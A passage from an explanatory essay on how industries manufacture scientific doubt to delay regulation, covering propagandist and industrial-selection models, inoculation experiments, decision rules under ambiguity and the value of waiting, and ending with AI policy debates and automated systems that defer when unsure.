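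Suppose a propagandist can run 50 trials. If he runs them as one study, it will point the wrong way only about 20% of the time, and he will subtract 0.20 from the log-odds on average. Five studies of ten trials each subtract 0.79. Fifty studies of one trial each subtract 4.5, because he can publish every failed trial and discard every successful one. Ten honest scientists running ten trials each add 2.0, so his 50 single-trial studies outweigh their work with half as much data.

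Nobody could publish a study of one patient, and a journal's editors would be suspicious if they received 22 of them. But an industry can apply the same reasoning by funding several short, small studies instead of one that could settle the matter. Selective sharing costs the industry even less, because other people pay for the research. The results are also harder to dismiss, because the scientists who produced them have no connection with the industry.

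The third version replaces the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist, who is the policy-makers' only source. In each round he reports one result that favours B and one that favours A. In the simulations, the policy-makers still moved towards the truth whenever the scientists did, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random.

In ten-trial studies, favourable results are slightly stronger on average than unfavourable ones, so a balanced pair, with one of each, adds about 0.11 to the log-odds. Two random results add 0.40, and all 20 results add 4.0. A policy-maker who starts at 25% and wants to be 95% sure would need about 1 round if she saw all the results, 10 with random reporting and 38 with balanced reporting. The Boykoffs found this kind of balanced reporting in American climate coverage.

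### What the model leaves out

The simulated policy-makers treat a result from the propagandist like any other. Suppose one of them knew that 20 scientists had each run a ten-trial study, and that the propagandist sends every result unfavourable to B. She should expect about five such results if B is better and about ten if B is worse. If exactly five arrive, she should become more confident in B, because that number is about 15 times as likely if B is better. Taking the same five studies at face value would wrongly make her less confident in B.

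Real officials seldom know how many studies exist or what a sender has left out, so they can't correct precisely for missing evidence. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that officials might adjust for filtered evidence or compare a suspected propagandist's results with everyone else's. The researchers warn that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

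The model also differs from the history in its outcome. When the propagandist wins, the policy-makers are confident in the wrong option. They keep option A because the evidence they have seen favours it, whereas a paralysed official keeps it despite the evidence.

The journalist's version comes closer, because the policy-maker's belief keeps rising and the result is delay. If the harms of the two errors justified acting at 50% belief, a policy-maker who gets balanced news should act after about 10 rounds. Because she insists on 95%, she waits another 28 rounds.

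### Funding the right scientists

A company can also bias a field without hiding or filtering any results. The main example in Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) is drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors expected these drugs to prevent heart attacks, but cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to test whether patients lived longer, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

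Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, who already preferred the quicker measure. When Winkle later found potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published many papers and sat on government advisory panels. By the mid-1980s, researchers without industry money were using the quicker measure too. In 1989, a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

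Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection, and they built a model to check that it could work on scientists whom money does not influence. In their simulations, 20 scientists compare a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, with no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time. Their methods differ, so the drug looks better to some than to others. A company pays for extra trials by scientists whose methods make the drug look better. Scientists occasionally leave, and each newcomer copies the methods of an existing scientist, most often a productive one.

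Suppose 5 of the 20 use a flattering method and everyone runs 75 trials a round. A newcomer has a 25% chance of learning that method. If the company pays for each of the five to run 100 extra trials, the chance rises to 44%. Over many newcomers, this can change what the whole field believes. The simulated communities reached the right answer less often as company funding increased.

Public funding can make the harm from industry grants worse. In one simulation, a public agency supported anyone who ran at least 75 trials a round. A scientist who could run 60 alone and had company funding for another 20 therefore also qualified for public money. The agency did much better when it ignored industry-funded work. That policy would be hard to defend to a scientist who had done good work with a company grant, although the harm in this model comes from the pattern of grants, not from anyone's dishonesty.

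A company that wants to create doubt can select scientists in the same way the makers of the heart drugs did, although those makers wanted doctors to believe in a benefit. Weatherall and colleagues, following Oreskes and Conway, describe how the cigarette companies' committee supported Wilhelm Hueper's research on asbestos. Hueper was right that asbestos causes lung cancer, and the companies could use his work to draw attention away from cigarettes.

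### Looking for the pattern in social media research

Cailin O'Connor, who helped develop the propagandist model, has since helped look for similar influence on research about social media. In the preprint *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that technology companies, unlike the cigarette companies, own the data that outsiders would need to show harm. In the models, an honest scientist can always run another test of option B, but researchers usually need a platform's permission to test its recommendation algorithm.

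One of their examples concerns the choice of statistical tests. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers counted results below a lenient threshold of *p* < 0.1. A collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 election used a stricter standard. It found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less, with a *p*-value of 0.015, but correcting for multiple comparisons raised the *p*-value to 0.076, and the researchers did not count the effect as significant. The correction was good practice for a study with many outcomes. Companies might apply strict tests to harms and lenient ones to benefits, but two studies by different teams can't show that they do so regularly.

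A more troubling example comes from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who report that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the election research, and that reviewers and editors did not know about them. They compare this to a factory fitting air filters only while someone measures its pollution.

In the second preprint, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common company ties are. They examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, searching public records for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but a reader could have identified them from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42%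 had ties that the journals' rules covered.

Only 21% of the authors had a tie to industry, compared with 49% of the papers, because a paper counts if any one of its authors has a tie. If papers had four authors picked at random from this group, about 61% would include someone with a tie. Long relationships were rarer, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of all the years of funding and collaboration.

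Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie somewhere among their authors, editors and reviewers. This estimate is less reliable because it extrapolates from 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

The finding closest to industrial selection is that ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. This fits the theory because companies would prefer the public to blame users for the harm. But the pattern could also arise because researchers who study users find it easier to collaborate with platforms. The 2026 preprint can't distinguish these explanations, or show whether company support makes scientists prominent or companies seek out scientists who already are. It also did not measure whether papers with ties reached more favourable conclusions than independent papers on the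 same topic, which would be better evidence of bias.

### What people do when they hear that scientists disagree

The models assume that people revise their beliefs in the right direction whenever they see evidence. Surveys suggest that ordinary people respond to scientific disagreement. Ding, Maibach and colleagues (2011), in *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions*, found that Americans who thought scientists disagreed about global warming were less likely to support climate policy. McCright (2013) largely confirmed this with a national survey from March 2012, but also found that people's politics influenced how much agreement they perceived. Some people may therefore have opposed climate policy before they concluded that scientists were divided.

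An experiment avoids that problem by randomly choosing who hears about the disagreement. Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, did this with 1,000 Americans and found that even modest dissent reduced support for regulation. People told that 80% of scientists agreed were significantly less supportive than people told that 98% did. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, which suggests that they had assumed nearly all scientists agreed. If so, a campaign would need only a small minority of dissenters, as long as the public heard about them.

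People don't seem to make the same assumption about climate change. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which some participants saw a discredited petition claiming that more than 31,000 American scientists rejected human-caused warming. In the larger experiment, with 755 people, participants who had not seen the petition estimated on average that 72% of climate scientists accepted human-caused warming, when in fact at least 97% do.

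The petition changed people's estimates of agreement much more than it changed their support for action:

| | Without the petition | With the petition | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller experiment: estimated agreement | 89.6% | 82.7% | 3% |
| Smaller experiment: support for action | 6.08 | 5.91 | 1%, not statistically significant |
| Larger experiment: estimated agreement | 72.4% | 63.1% | 6% |
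| Larger experiment: support for action | 5.44 | 5.24 | 2% |

All participants in the smaller experiment had seen a message a week earlier saying that 97% of climate scientists agree, which helps explain their higher estimates.

Logemann and colleagues interpret the results to mean that doubt about scientific agreement reduces belief and worry, and that this reduction weakens support for action. The effect sizes fit this interpretation. But the experiments randomised only who saw the petition, so they can't fully establish the order of the steps that followed. The petition was also false, whereas many historical campaigns used accurate statements.

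Correcting people's estimates of scientific agreement has a similarly limited effect. In 2016 Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov reported in *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* that giving Americans facts about this agreement changed their beliefs in the short run but did not make them more willing to support government action or donate money. Two German experiments that Logemann and colleagues describe raised people's estimates without changing their wider attitudes. However, several meta-analyses have found positive effects on attitudes. Perhaps there was less room for improvement in Germany, where more people already accept human-caused warming.

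### Whether a warning about the tactic helps

In psychology, an inoculation is a warning given to people before they encounter a misleading argument. John Cook and colleagues tested one in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017). Participants read a mock news article that set mainstream climate scientists against contrarians. Some first read an explanation of how the tobacco industry had used "false balance" to confuse the public. The article lowered perceived scientific agreement among people who had no warning, and the explanation largely prevented this.

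The same year Sander van der Linden and colleagues published *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, an online experiment with 2,167 Americans that used the petition. They measured how each participant's estimate of scientific agreement changed:

| What participants saw | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|
| The fact that 97% of climate scientists agree | up about 20 points |
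| The petition | down about 9 points |
| The fact, then the petition | almost no change |
| The fact, a general warning, then the petition | up about 6.5 points |
| The fact, a detailed warning, then the petition | up about 13 points |

The general warning said that some groups try to mislead the public about scientific agreement. The detailed warning also explained the petition's flaws, such as how few of its signatories were climate scientists. The detailed warning preserved about two thirds of the benefit of the original fact, and the general warning preserved about a third. A warning therefore seems to work better if it addresses the specific claim, but campaigners can change their claims faster than educators can prepare warnings.

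Later tests have had mixed results. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues repeated the petition experiment in 2020 with a week between the warning and the petition, and again found that the warning protected people's estimates. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023) describes a much larger test of six kinds of inoculation, none of which detectably changed people's belief in climate change. The tests ruled out effects as large as 0.20 standard deviations, a size psychologists usually call small.

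The 12-country test was not a straightforward failure to replicate the 2017 experiments, because it used different inoculations and measured a different outcome. Its six inoculations appealed to such things as trust in scientists, accuracy and positive emotions, and did not explain the tobacco industry's tactics. It asked people what they themselves believed, whereas the 2017 experiments mainly changed what people thought scientists believed. Researchers have much less evidence that a warning about manufactured doubt changes support for a law, and the participants in all these experiments were members of the public, not officials reviewing studies.

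### Would the delays have happened anyway?

Weatherall and colleagues claim that their model describes something that could happen, and that together with the historical record it gives strong reasons to think the tobacco campaign was an important cause of delay. The model counters one objection, that real findings couldn't mislead a rational policy-maker. It can't show how many years of delay the campaign caused, because nobody knows how many studies a senator in 1960 read or what else influenced his vote.

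The main rival explanation is that regulation would have been slow anyway. A law usually needs both convincing evidence and enough political support, so it has to wait for whichever comes later. Suppose cigarette companies delayed general acceptance of the evidence from 1958 to 1964. The campaign then delayed the law by six years if legislators were ready to act in 1958, but not at all if they would not have taken on a popular product and a rich industry before 1965. The campaign may also have slowed the growth of political support, since fewer people demand protection from a danger they think is unproven.

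The histories suggest that doubt affects some decisions more than others. It probably mattered a good deal to the first cigarette warnings, which cost little and depended heavily on whether people believed the evidence. It explains less of the delay in regulating CFCs in refrigerators, where the lack of a cheap substitute was a real obstacle.

The leaded gasoline industry's influence on research may have mattered more than its influence on opinion. Officials had little independent evidence from 1926 to 1965, so the industry could have caused decades of delay even if they had weighed the available studies perfectly. Neither version of the propagandist model covers this case, since both assume that independent scientists keep testing option B. This explanation also assumes that the government would otherwise have paid for the study its own committee requested in 1926.

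Climate policy is the hardest case to judge. The experiments suggest that reports of disagreement reduce public support slightly, and a slight reduction can decide a close vote. The House passed its 2009 emissions bill by 219 votes to 212. But an effect as small as the one Logemann and colleagues measured could not have produced the Senate's unanimous vote against a Kyoto-style treaty in 1997.

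## What the campaigns exploited in the decision-maker

Even a slight loss of public support may be enough to stop an official who is already inclined to leave things alone. The five main campaigns all dealt with officials whose position made doing nothing easy:

| Case | Default | Who had to prove their case | Who controlled the evidence | Main tactic | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
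| Leaded gasoline | On sale | Critics | Mostly the industry, from 1926 to 1965 | Calling typical lead levels natural and demanding proof of harm | Independent measurements, a 1970 law about danger and a 1976 court ruling |
| Cigarettes | On sale | Critics | Mostly independent scientists | Paying for research and calling for more | The 1964 Surgeon General's report, followed by weak laws |
| Secondhand smoke | Smoking allowed | Those who wanted a ban | Mostly independent scientists | Changing the rules of evidence | Local smoking bans, which larger governments later copied |
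| CFCs | On sale | Regulators | Independent and industry-funded scientists | Demanding a measured loss of ozone | The threat of American regulation, the ozone hole and profitable substitutes |
| Fossil fuels | No limits on emissions | Regulators | Mostly independent scientists | Stressing uncertainty and asking for "balance" | A 2007 court ruling and a 2009 finding, which EPA repealed in 2026 |

In every row, the default favoured the companies, and whoever wanted a restriction bore the burden of proof. The companies' control of the evidence varied much more. Only the lead industry came close to controlling the research in its field, so a company can evidently delay regulation without that much control.

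New evidence helped to end each delay but rarely did so alone. Usually, officials also faced a different standard of proof, as when Congress changed the one for fuel additives, or a different cost of acting, as when substitutes for CFCs became available. For tobacco, the level of government also mattered. Smith and McDaniel (2016) write in *The Policy Dystopia Model* that tobacco control succeeded from the bottom up, through local policies that states and national governments adopted only later. One likely reason is that a town council that wrongly bans smoking in restaurants does less damage than a national legislature that makes the same mistake, so the council can reasonably act on weaker evidence, and others can then see the results.

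The table can't show how much the default mattered, because the default was the same in every case. The heart-drug companies that Holman and Bruner studied offer a rough comparison. They needed doctors to start prescribing their drugs, so they paid for research that created confidence instead of doubt.

### "Could not be sure"

On 21 December 2004 an American federal task force reported on whether to let people import prescription drugs from Canada. It "could not be sure" that the drugs would be safe, so it recommended keeping the imports illegal. The next day the Forest Service decided that it could not be sure logging would harm the environment, and it dropped its requirements to prepare environmental impact statements for forest plans and to protect "viable" species from logging.

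In *SCAMming environmental policy*, the sociologist William Freudenburg argues that outcomes often depend less on what an agency knows than on what it does when it doesn't know. *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* (2008), which he wrote with colleagues, names the tactic that exploits this. Most scientific findings are probabilistic, so a company that persuades an agency to wait for an unambiguous justification can defeat or postpone most regulations, often for decades. The company doesn't need to bribe or take over the agency, because even an honest agency won't regulate it while waiting for certainty.

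The Forest Service removed protections that were already in force because nobody had proved that logging would do harm. In this case the burden of proof fell on the side that wanted to keep the default.

Freudenburg divides scientific answers into yes, no and maybe, and puts the great majority under maybe. These categories describe how a demand for certainty works, but they are a poor guide for an official because they put a 20% chance of harm together with a 96% chance. An official who treats every maybe alike has already given the campaign's organizers most of what they want. The 2008 paper offers only exploratory evidence that the tactic is common, since Freudenburg and his colleagues looked at controversies that other people had already documented.

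The epidemiologist David Michaels told Pacific Standard that a company that creates a controversy can argue about the science and avoid the question of policy. One of his cases was beryllium, a light metal whose dust scars the lungs. The Department of Energy eventually updated its exposure limit, but the limit for private workplaces dated from 1949 until OSHA lowered it in January 2017, when Michaels was running the agency.

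### Sorting the 28 tactics

Goldberg and Vandenberg call the five tactics that all their groups used "the most effective features of manufactured doubt", but their method can't support this. They chose their five groups because other researchers had already documented them well, and all five had succeeded in spreading doubt. A tactic that every threatened company tries would also turn up in all five, whether or not it works. If 80% of such companies attacked the design of unfavourable studies, five picked at random would all have done so about a third of the time, even if the attacks achieved nothing. Measuring effectiveness would require studying failed campaigns as well.

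The counts also depend on how one divides the tactics. Goldberg and Vandenberg record only the tobacco industry as "inappropriately" questioning causality, but four of the five groups as blaming other causes, which is a common way of questioning causality. They also count tactics that a group had only planned to use, and they acknowledge that a blank in their table may just mean that nobody has found the documents.

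The list is more useful for asking what each tactic needs from its target. Goldberg and Vandenberg sort the tactics by audience: scientists, officials, the public and the courts. But an audience can be hard to pin down. They assign attacks on study design to scientists, although British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International sent the UK government hundreds of pages of such attacks. Sorting by how the decision-maker handles evidence gives a different picture:

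| What the decision-maker does | Tactics that benefit |
|---|---|
| Sets a very high threshold | Absolutist language such as "sound science"; questioning causality; blaming other causes; dictating how to measure harm |
| Keeps a default that favours the sender | Appeals to liberty and warnings of overregulation; slippery-slope arguments; presenting the harm as normal; changing the product so that it seems healthier |
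| Judges studies singly | Attacking study designs; misrepresenting data, for instance by cherry-picking |
| Sets no deadline | Overwhelming agencies; abusing requests for data; exploiting a victim's lack of money |
| Gives interested sources no discount | Recruiting reputable supporters; suppressing findings; publishing misleading papers; hosting one-sided conferences; avoiding or abusing peer review; posing as a defender of health; hiding one's involvement; abusing credentials |

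This sorting is a matter of judgement, and several tactics could go in more than one row. It covers 21 of the 28 tactics. The other seven are public relations plans, appeals to the mass media, exploiting scientific illiteracy, appeals to emotion, straw men, attacks on opponents and influence on government. These work mainly through voters or political pressure, so an agency can't protect itself from them just by weighing evidence better.

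None of the tactics that all five groups used falls in the row about defaults. Three concern single studies or interested sources, one is absolutist language, and one is political influence. But the default may have been the companies' greatest advantage. It isn't among the tactics because the companies already had it.

Most of these features do harm mainly in combination. In the cigarette pack example, an official who judged six good studies one at a time stayed at 50% when they should have reached 99.8%. That mistake would stop an official who required 95%, but not one who required only 10%. Similarly, the lack of a deadline matters much less to an official who is already sure enough to act. A coal miner with black lung disease is in a worse position, because he may have to keep paying for a case that the company can afford to prolong.

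Officials can discount interested sources only if they know who those sources are, so hiding involvement belongs in the last row. They can also trust a known source too much. Goldberg and Vandenberg describe a Marshall Institute report that attributed global warming to the sun and left out graphs that suggested otherwise. Cabinet members praised it. Sometimes the government is the interested source. The Department of Defense contaminated drinking water with perchlorate, a chemical in rocket fuel that interferes with the body's use of iodine, and Goldberg and Vandenberg argue that the federal government had a stake in playing down the danger.

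### When the probability is only a range

Officials often can't assign a single probability to a hazard. One expert may say 0.3 and another 0.9, with no good way to choose between them. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called ambiguity, and many people dislike it. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning color is red or black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can justify both preferences.

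Campaigns create ambiguity, which officials dislike. Whether that dislike leads them to do nothing depends on how they handle the range of possibilities.

The worst-case rule comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The official works out each option's expected result at every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if they followed this rule. One condition, a formal version of ambiguity aversion, is that someone who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either bet alone. With the second urn, a person may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, but prefer to choose the colour by tossing a coin, because that guarantees a chance of winning of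 exactly one half.

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, proposed a different rule, under which people leave the default only if the alternative is better at every probability in the range. If it is better at some and worse at others, they can't rank the two options, so they keep the default.

The hazard from the first section costs 100 if it is real and nobody acts, and prevention costs 10. If experts put the probability that the hazard is real between 0.3 and 0.9, the expected cost of waiting is between 30 and 90, while acting always costs 10. Acting has the better worst case and is better at every probability in the range, so both rules recommend it even though the range is very wide.

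Suppose a campaign finds a credible expert who puts the probability at 0.05. The expected loss from waiting is then only 5, so acting is no longer better at every probability under consideration, and a decision-maker following Bewley's rule stays with the default. One following the worst-case rule still acts, because the highest expected loss from waiting is still 90.

Bewley's rule therefore lets a single dissenter block action. If 19 experts put the probability of harm at 0.9 and one puts it at 0.05, the average is about 0.86, and waiting has an expected loss of 86. But an official who includes all 20 opinions in the range and applies Bewley's rule will not spend 10 to prevent the harm. A company can stall such an official with one dissenter, without persuading the other 19 experts.

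Doubt about the remedy works differently. Suppose the substitute for the dangerous product might itself turn out to be toxic, which would cost a further 200. Nobody knows how likely this is, and estimates range from 0 to 0.5. The expected cost of acting now runs from 10 to 110, and the worst-case rule stops too:

| Chance that the hazard is real | Chance that the remedy costs a further 200 | Worst expected cost of waiting | Worst expected cost of acting | Worst-case rule | Bewley's rule |
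|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0 | 90 | 10 | acts | acts |
| 0.05 to 0.9 | 0 | 90 | 10 | acts | waits |
| 0.05 to 0.9 | exactly 0.25 | 90 | 60 | acts | waits |
| 0.05 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 | 90 | 110 | waits | waits |

The third row shows that the expense of the remedy alone does not explain why the worst-case official fails to act. If the official knows that the chance of a toxic substitute is exactly 0.25, acting costs 60 on average and is still the better choice. Replacing 0.25 with a range centred on it is enough to stop the official from acting.

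Companies have often raised doubts about remedies, as DuPont did when it warned of the economic cost of controlling CFCs. Smith and McDaniel describe tobacco companies recruiting a police representative to say a policy will increase smuggling, or a social reformer to say it will hurt the poor. These arguments may be right, and an official should consider them. They also help explain how a campaign could delay even an official who takes the worst case seriously.

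Bewley's rule gives the opposite result when the protective measure is already in force and a company wants to remove it. If the hazard's probability is again between 0.05 and 0.9, removal would be better at 0.05 but much worse at 0.9, so the official keeps the measure. The worst-case official ignores the default and also keeps it. Ambiguity aversion alone therefore does not stall a decision or favour the maker of a dangerous product. Its effect depends on what happens if nobody acts and on whether the doubt concerns the hazard or the remedy.

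If someone can't rank two options, reason alone does not require them to stay with the one they already have. Bewley writes that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality", although he argues that the two are consistent. In *On Deciding When to Decide*, Gilboa and Wang (2017) suggest one good reason to stay, which is that the default may carry information. An employee who knows little about pensions might sensibly accept the standard contribution, assuming that whoever designed the form set it at the level that suits most people.

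An official can apply the same test to a product. If a regulator examined a medicine before approving it, its sale is some evidence that it is safe. Leaded gasoline went on sale without anyone's approval, so its sale was no evidence of safety.

The worst-case rule isn't a good general defence against manufactured doubt. An official following it would spend 10 on a hazard whose probability lies between 0 and 0.11, because the expected loss from waiting could be as high as 11. Anyone who wants a restriction, such as a competitor selling a substitute, would only need to raise the top of the range a little. An official who asks how much support each end of the range has is harder to manipulate from either direction, but this requires the kind of judgement the range was supposed to avoid.

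### When waiting for information pays

The economists Arrow and Fisher argued for patience in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a developer wants to build on a wilderness. If the government refuses this year, it can still agree next year, but if it agrees now, nobody can restore the wilderness later. Waiting therefore has a value beyond the ordinary costs and benefits, because the government may learn something that changes its decision. Economists call this quasi-option value. The OECD lists three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible decision, and an opportunity to learn.

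In Arrow and Fisher's example, waiting protects the wilderness. When a harmful product is already on sale, waiting lets the harm continue, and some of that harm may be permanent. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and a child who has lost IQ points to lead will not get them back. Money spent on prevention may also be impossible to recover, as when a company builds a new factory that turns out to be unnecessary. Quasi-option value favours whichever choice is easier to undo, and sometimes that is acting now.

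It also matters how likely the official is to learn anything. In the first section's example, a study due in a year was certain to settle whether the hazard was real. Suppose instead that it has only a chance *s* of doing so. As before, a real hazard does 5 in damage during the year, and prevention then costs 10 and stops the rest. If the study settles nothing, the official acts at the end of the year anyway. The expected cost of waiting is:

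5 × *p* + *s* × 10 × *p* + (1 − *s*) × 10

The first part is the damage during the year. The second is the cost of prevention if the study shows that the hazard is real, and the third is its cost if the study is inconclusive. Acting now costs 10, so waiting is better only if *s* is large enough:

| Probability that the hazard is real | Chance of settling the question that justifies a year's wait |
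|---|---|
| 0.2 | above about 13% |
| 0.5 | above 50% |
| 0.6 | above 75% |
| 0.7 | none is high enough |

As the hazard becomes more probable, the study has to be more decisive to justify waiting for it, because the official is less likely to save the cost of prevention and more likely to suffer the year's damage. Above a probability of two thirds, even a perfect study isn't worth the wait. An official who keeps asking for better evidence as the danger becomes clearer is therefore making a mistake, since the case for waiting is getting weaker.

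Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the consequences become clearer on their own with time, whatever the government decides. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning." The assumption often fails when an interested party promises future evidence, because that party can influence whether the evidence ever comes. It can fund short studies of healthy adults, dispute each result, or pay for excellent research on some other question.

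Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the company says that next year's study has an 80% chance of settling the matter, but the true chance is 10% because the company will contest whatever it finds. If the official waits and the question is still open, the company makes the same promise again. The expected total cost depends heavily on what the official does then:

| What the official does | If the chance really is 80% a year | If it is only 10% a year |
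|---|---|---|
| Acts now | 10 | 10 |
| Waits one year, then acts unless the study has shown there is no hazard | 8.5 | 12 |
| Waits until some study settles the question | 8.1 | about 26 |

A deadline does little harm if the company is honest and prevents most of the loss if it isn't, so the official can set one without knowing which is true or accusing anyone of bad faith. But the official has to say in advance what will happen when the year is up, because otherwise the company's next promise will sound as convincing as its first. In 1974 DuPont asked for two or three years, and five years later it was still arguing that nobody had detected any loss of ozone.

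Sometimes decision-makers can get the information they are waiting for only by acting. David Michaels gives an example in *Manufactured Uncertainty* (2006). Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected that the vessel head of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio was damaged. When the plant's operator refused to shut it down for an inspection, the staff prepared an order to force the shutdown. A manager who wanted to protect the operator's finances demanded "absolute proof" of the damage first, which only the shutdown and inspection could have provided. When the plant shut down in February 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the vessel head, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the reactor's pressure.

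The tobacco companies made a similar demand when they asked for evidence of how standardised packs affected real purchases before any country had introduced them. In such cases the decision-maker learns nothing useful by waiting, but may learn a great deal from a small or reversible step, such as an inspection or a trial in one region.

### Fair criticism and the tobacco comparison

Science journalist Gary Taubes (2026), in *"Bad Air" or the Tobacco Industry Playbook?*, objects that people now use the history of manufactured doubt to dismiss reasonable critics. After he argued in *The Atlantic* in June 2026 that the concept of ultra-processed food will do more harm than good, a reader sarcastically praised his work "in replicating Big Tobacco's campaign to seed doubts".

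The comparison was already in the news. Three weeks earlier, the *American Journal of Public Health* had published a collection of papers on ultra-processed food and the tobacco industry. In The New Lede's *Researchers call for urgent new policies to rein in ultra-processed foods*, Nicholas Chartres, who contributed to the collection, called the evidence of harm "unequivocal" and said the food industry was using "the same tactics the tobacco industry used in their fight to delay regulation".

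Taubes thinks the accusation rests on a bad inference: health authorities were right about tobacco and its executives, so they must be right whenever an industry is involved. He argues that science depends on scepticism and stops working when researchers consider their goal too important for criticism. His main example is the claim that salt causes high blood pressure. He says the evidence for it has always been "exceedingly weak", and that most of the researchers who tested it already believed it. In his account, the food industry had to look for outsiders to examine the evidence, and those outsiders wanted to be paid, which let critics dismiss their results as industry-funded. He says these researchers were seeding doubt, but "that doubt should have been there all along".

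He is right about the inference. Even a proven campaign is weak evidence that the product is dangerous, because a company also has reason to fight a false accusation. The archival work on food doesn't solve this problem. Texas Public Radio's *Big tobacco hooked us on ultra-processed foods* (2026) reports Laura Schmidt's finding that Philip Morris, which once owned Kraft, used flavour technology from cigarettes to develop Lunchables, a packaged children's meal. That is evidence about how a company designed a product, but it doesn't show that anyone manufactured doubt about the product's safety, let alone that Taubes did.

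Taubes's salt example is weaker. In 2001 Frank Sacks and colleagues published the DASH-Sodium trial, which gave 412 adults prepared meals with three levels of salt. Blood pressure fell as salt intake fell. The trial didn't measure heart attacks or strokes, so people can still reasonably argue about how much salt restriction helps, but the effect on blood pressure is much better established than Taubes suggests.

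The problem he describes for industry-funded researchers is real, but there is a better response than ignoring either the funding or the research, which is to discount a study according to whether its funder could have hidden an unfavourable result. Suppose a study has a 60% chance of a favourable result if a food is safe and a 20% chance if it is harmful. A favourable result from an honest laboratory is then three times as likely if the food is safe. If a company can run three such studies and publish only a favourable one, its announcement is 1.9 times as likely if the food is safe. If it can run ten, the figure is 1.1, and the announcement is almost worthless as evidence. But if the company registers a single study in advance and has to publish the result, the study should count in full. A researcher with industry money can therefore earn a hearing by giving up the ability to hide unfavourable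 results.

The same discount should apply to people who have other reasons to want a particular answer. The New Lede reports that the researchers coordinated their papers with the launch of Fed UP!, a campaign to expose the harms of ultra-processed food, and that Schmidt backs the campaign. Her archival findings may still be right, but readers should ask whether she would have published documents that pointed the other way.

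Goldberg and Vandenberg warn that some of their 28 tactics have legitimate uses, and that the tactics should not all carry equal weight as evidence of deceit. For example, if 90% of doubt campaigns and 60% of honest critics attacked the design of studies, seeing such an attack would multiply the odds of a campaign by only 1.5. If 80% of campaigns but only 4% of honest critics hid unfavourable findings, discovering a hidden finding would multiply the odds by 20. Outsiders usually see attacks on study design but learn about hidden findings only through leaks or lawsuits, so an early accusation of manufactured doubt will often be a guess.

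The targets of such accusations don't always respond with better arguments. *Facts vs. Passion*, from the National Association of Scholars, answers Naomi Oreskes's attack on a report by the organisation, which has been sceptical of climate science. It proposes to examine her other work to judge "her qualifications as a critic", and remarks on her passion. Neither side's character can settle whether the report was right.

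A similar argument has begun over artificial intelligence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper and colleagues warn that demanding strong evidence before regulating could lead governments to neglect serious risks, especially since AI companies control much of the information. They cite the tobacco and fossil-fuel campaigns as precedents, and want early regulation to concentrate on producing evidence. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who defended evidence-based policy in *Science* the same year, also want governments to speed up the production of evidence, so the two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. One Percent Rule's *AI And The Merchants of Doubt* points out that the analogy with tobacco is imperfect, because cigarette companies spread doubt about a finished product after scientists knew enough to act, whereas developers are still changing AI systems.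 The essay considers doubt useful if the doubter names an evidence threshold and someone with the authority to test the system against it.

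## Automated decision-makers that abstain or defer when unsure

An engineer can write an evidence threshold into a program. For example, a bank's software might approve a loan by itself only if it estimates at least a 90% chance that the applicant will repay, and send all other applications to a loan officer. An automated system that is too unsure can abstain, which means declining to answer or act, or defer, which means passing the case to a person. A cautious automated decider is built to abstain, defer or keep the default when its uncertainty passes a set level.

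Engineers have good reasons to want systems that abstain or defer when unsure. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent evaluations in which language models, the programs behind chatbots, were still poor at declining questions that nobody can answer reliably. Many systems therefore need more caution, but anyone who gains when a system does nothing has a reason to make it unsure.

### How a program decides that it is too unsure

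In the simplest design, the program gives a probability to each possible answer and abstains if the highest one, its confidence score, is below a cut-off. The right cut-off depends on the costs of a wrong answer and of a human review. If a wrong answer costs $100 and a review costs $10 and is always right, the program should answer only when its confidence is above 0.9. The same calculation applies to an official who can spend $10 to prevent a loss of $100.

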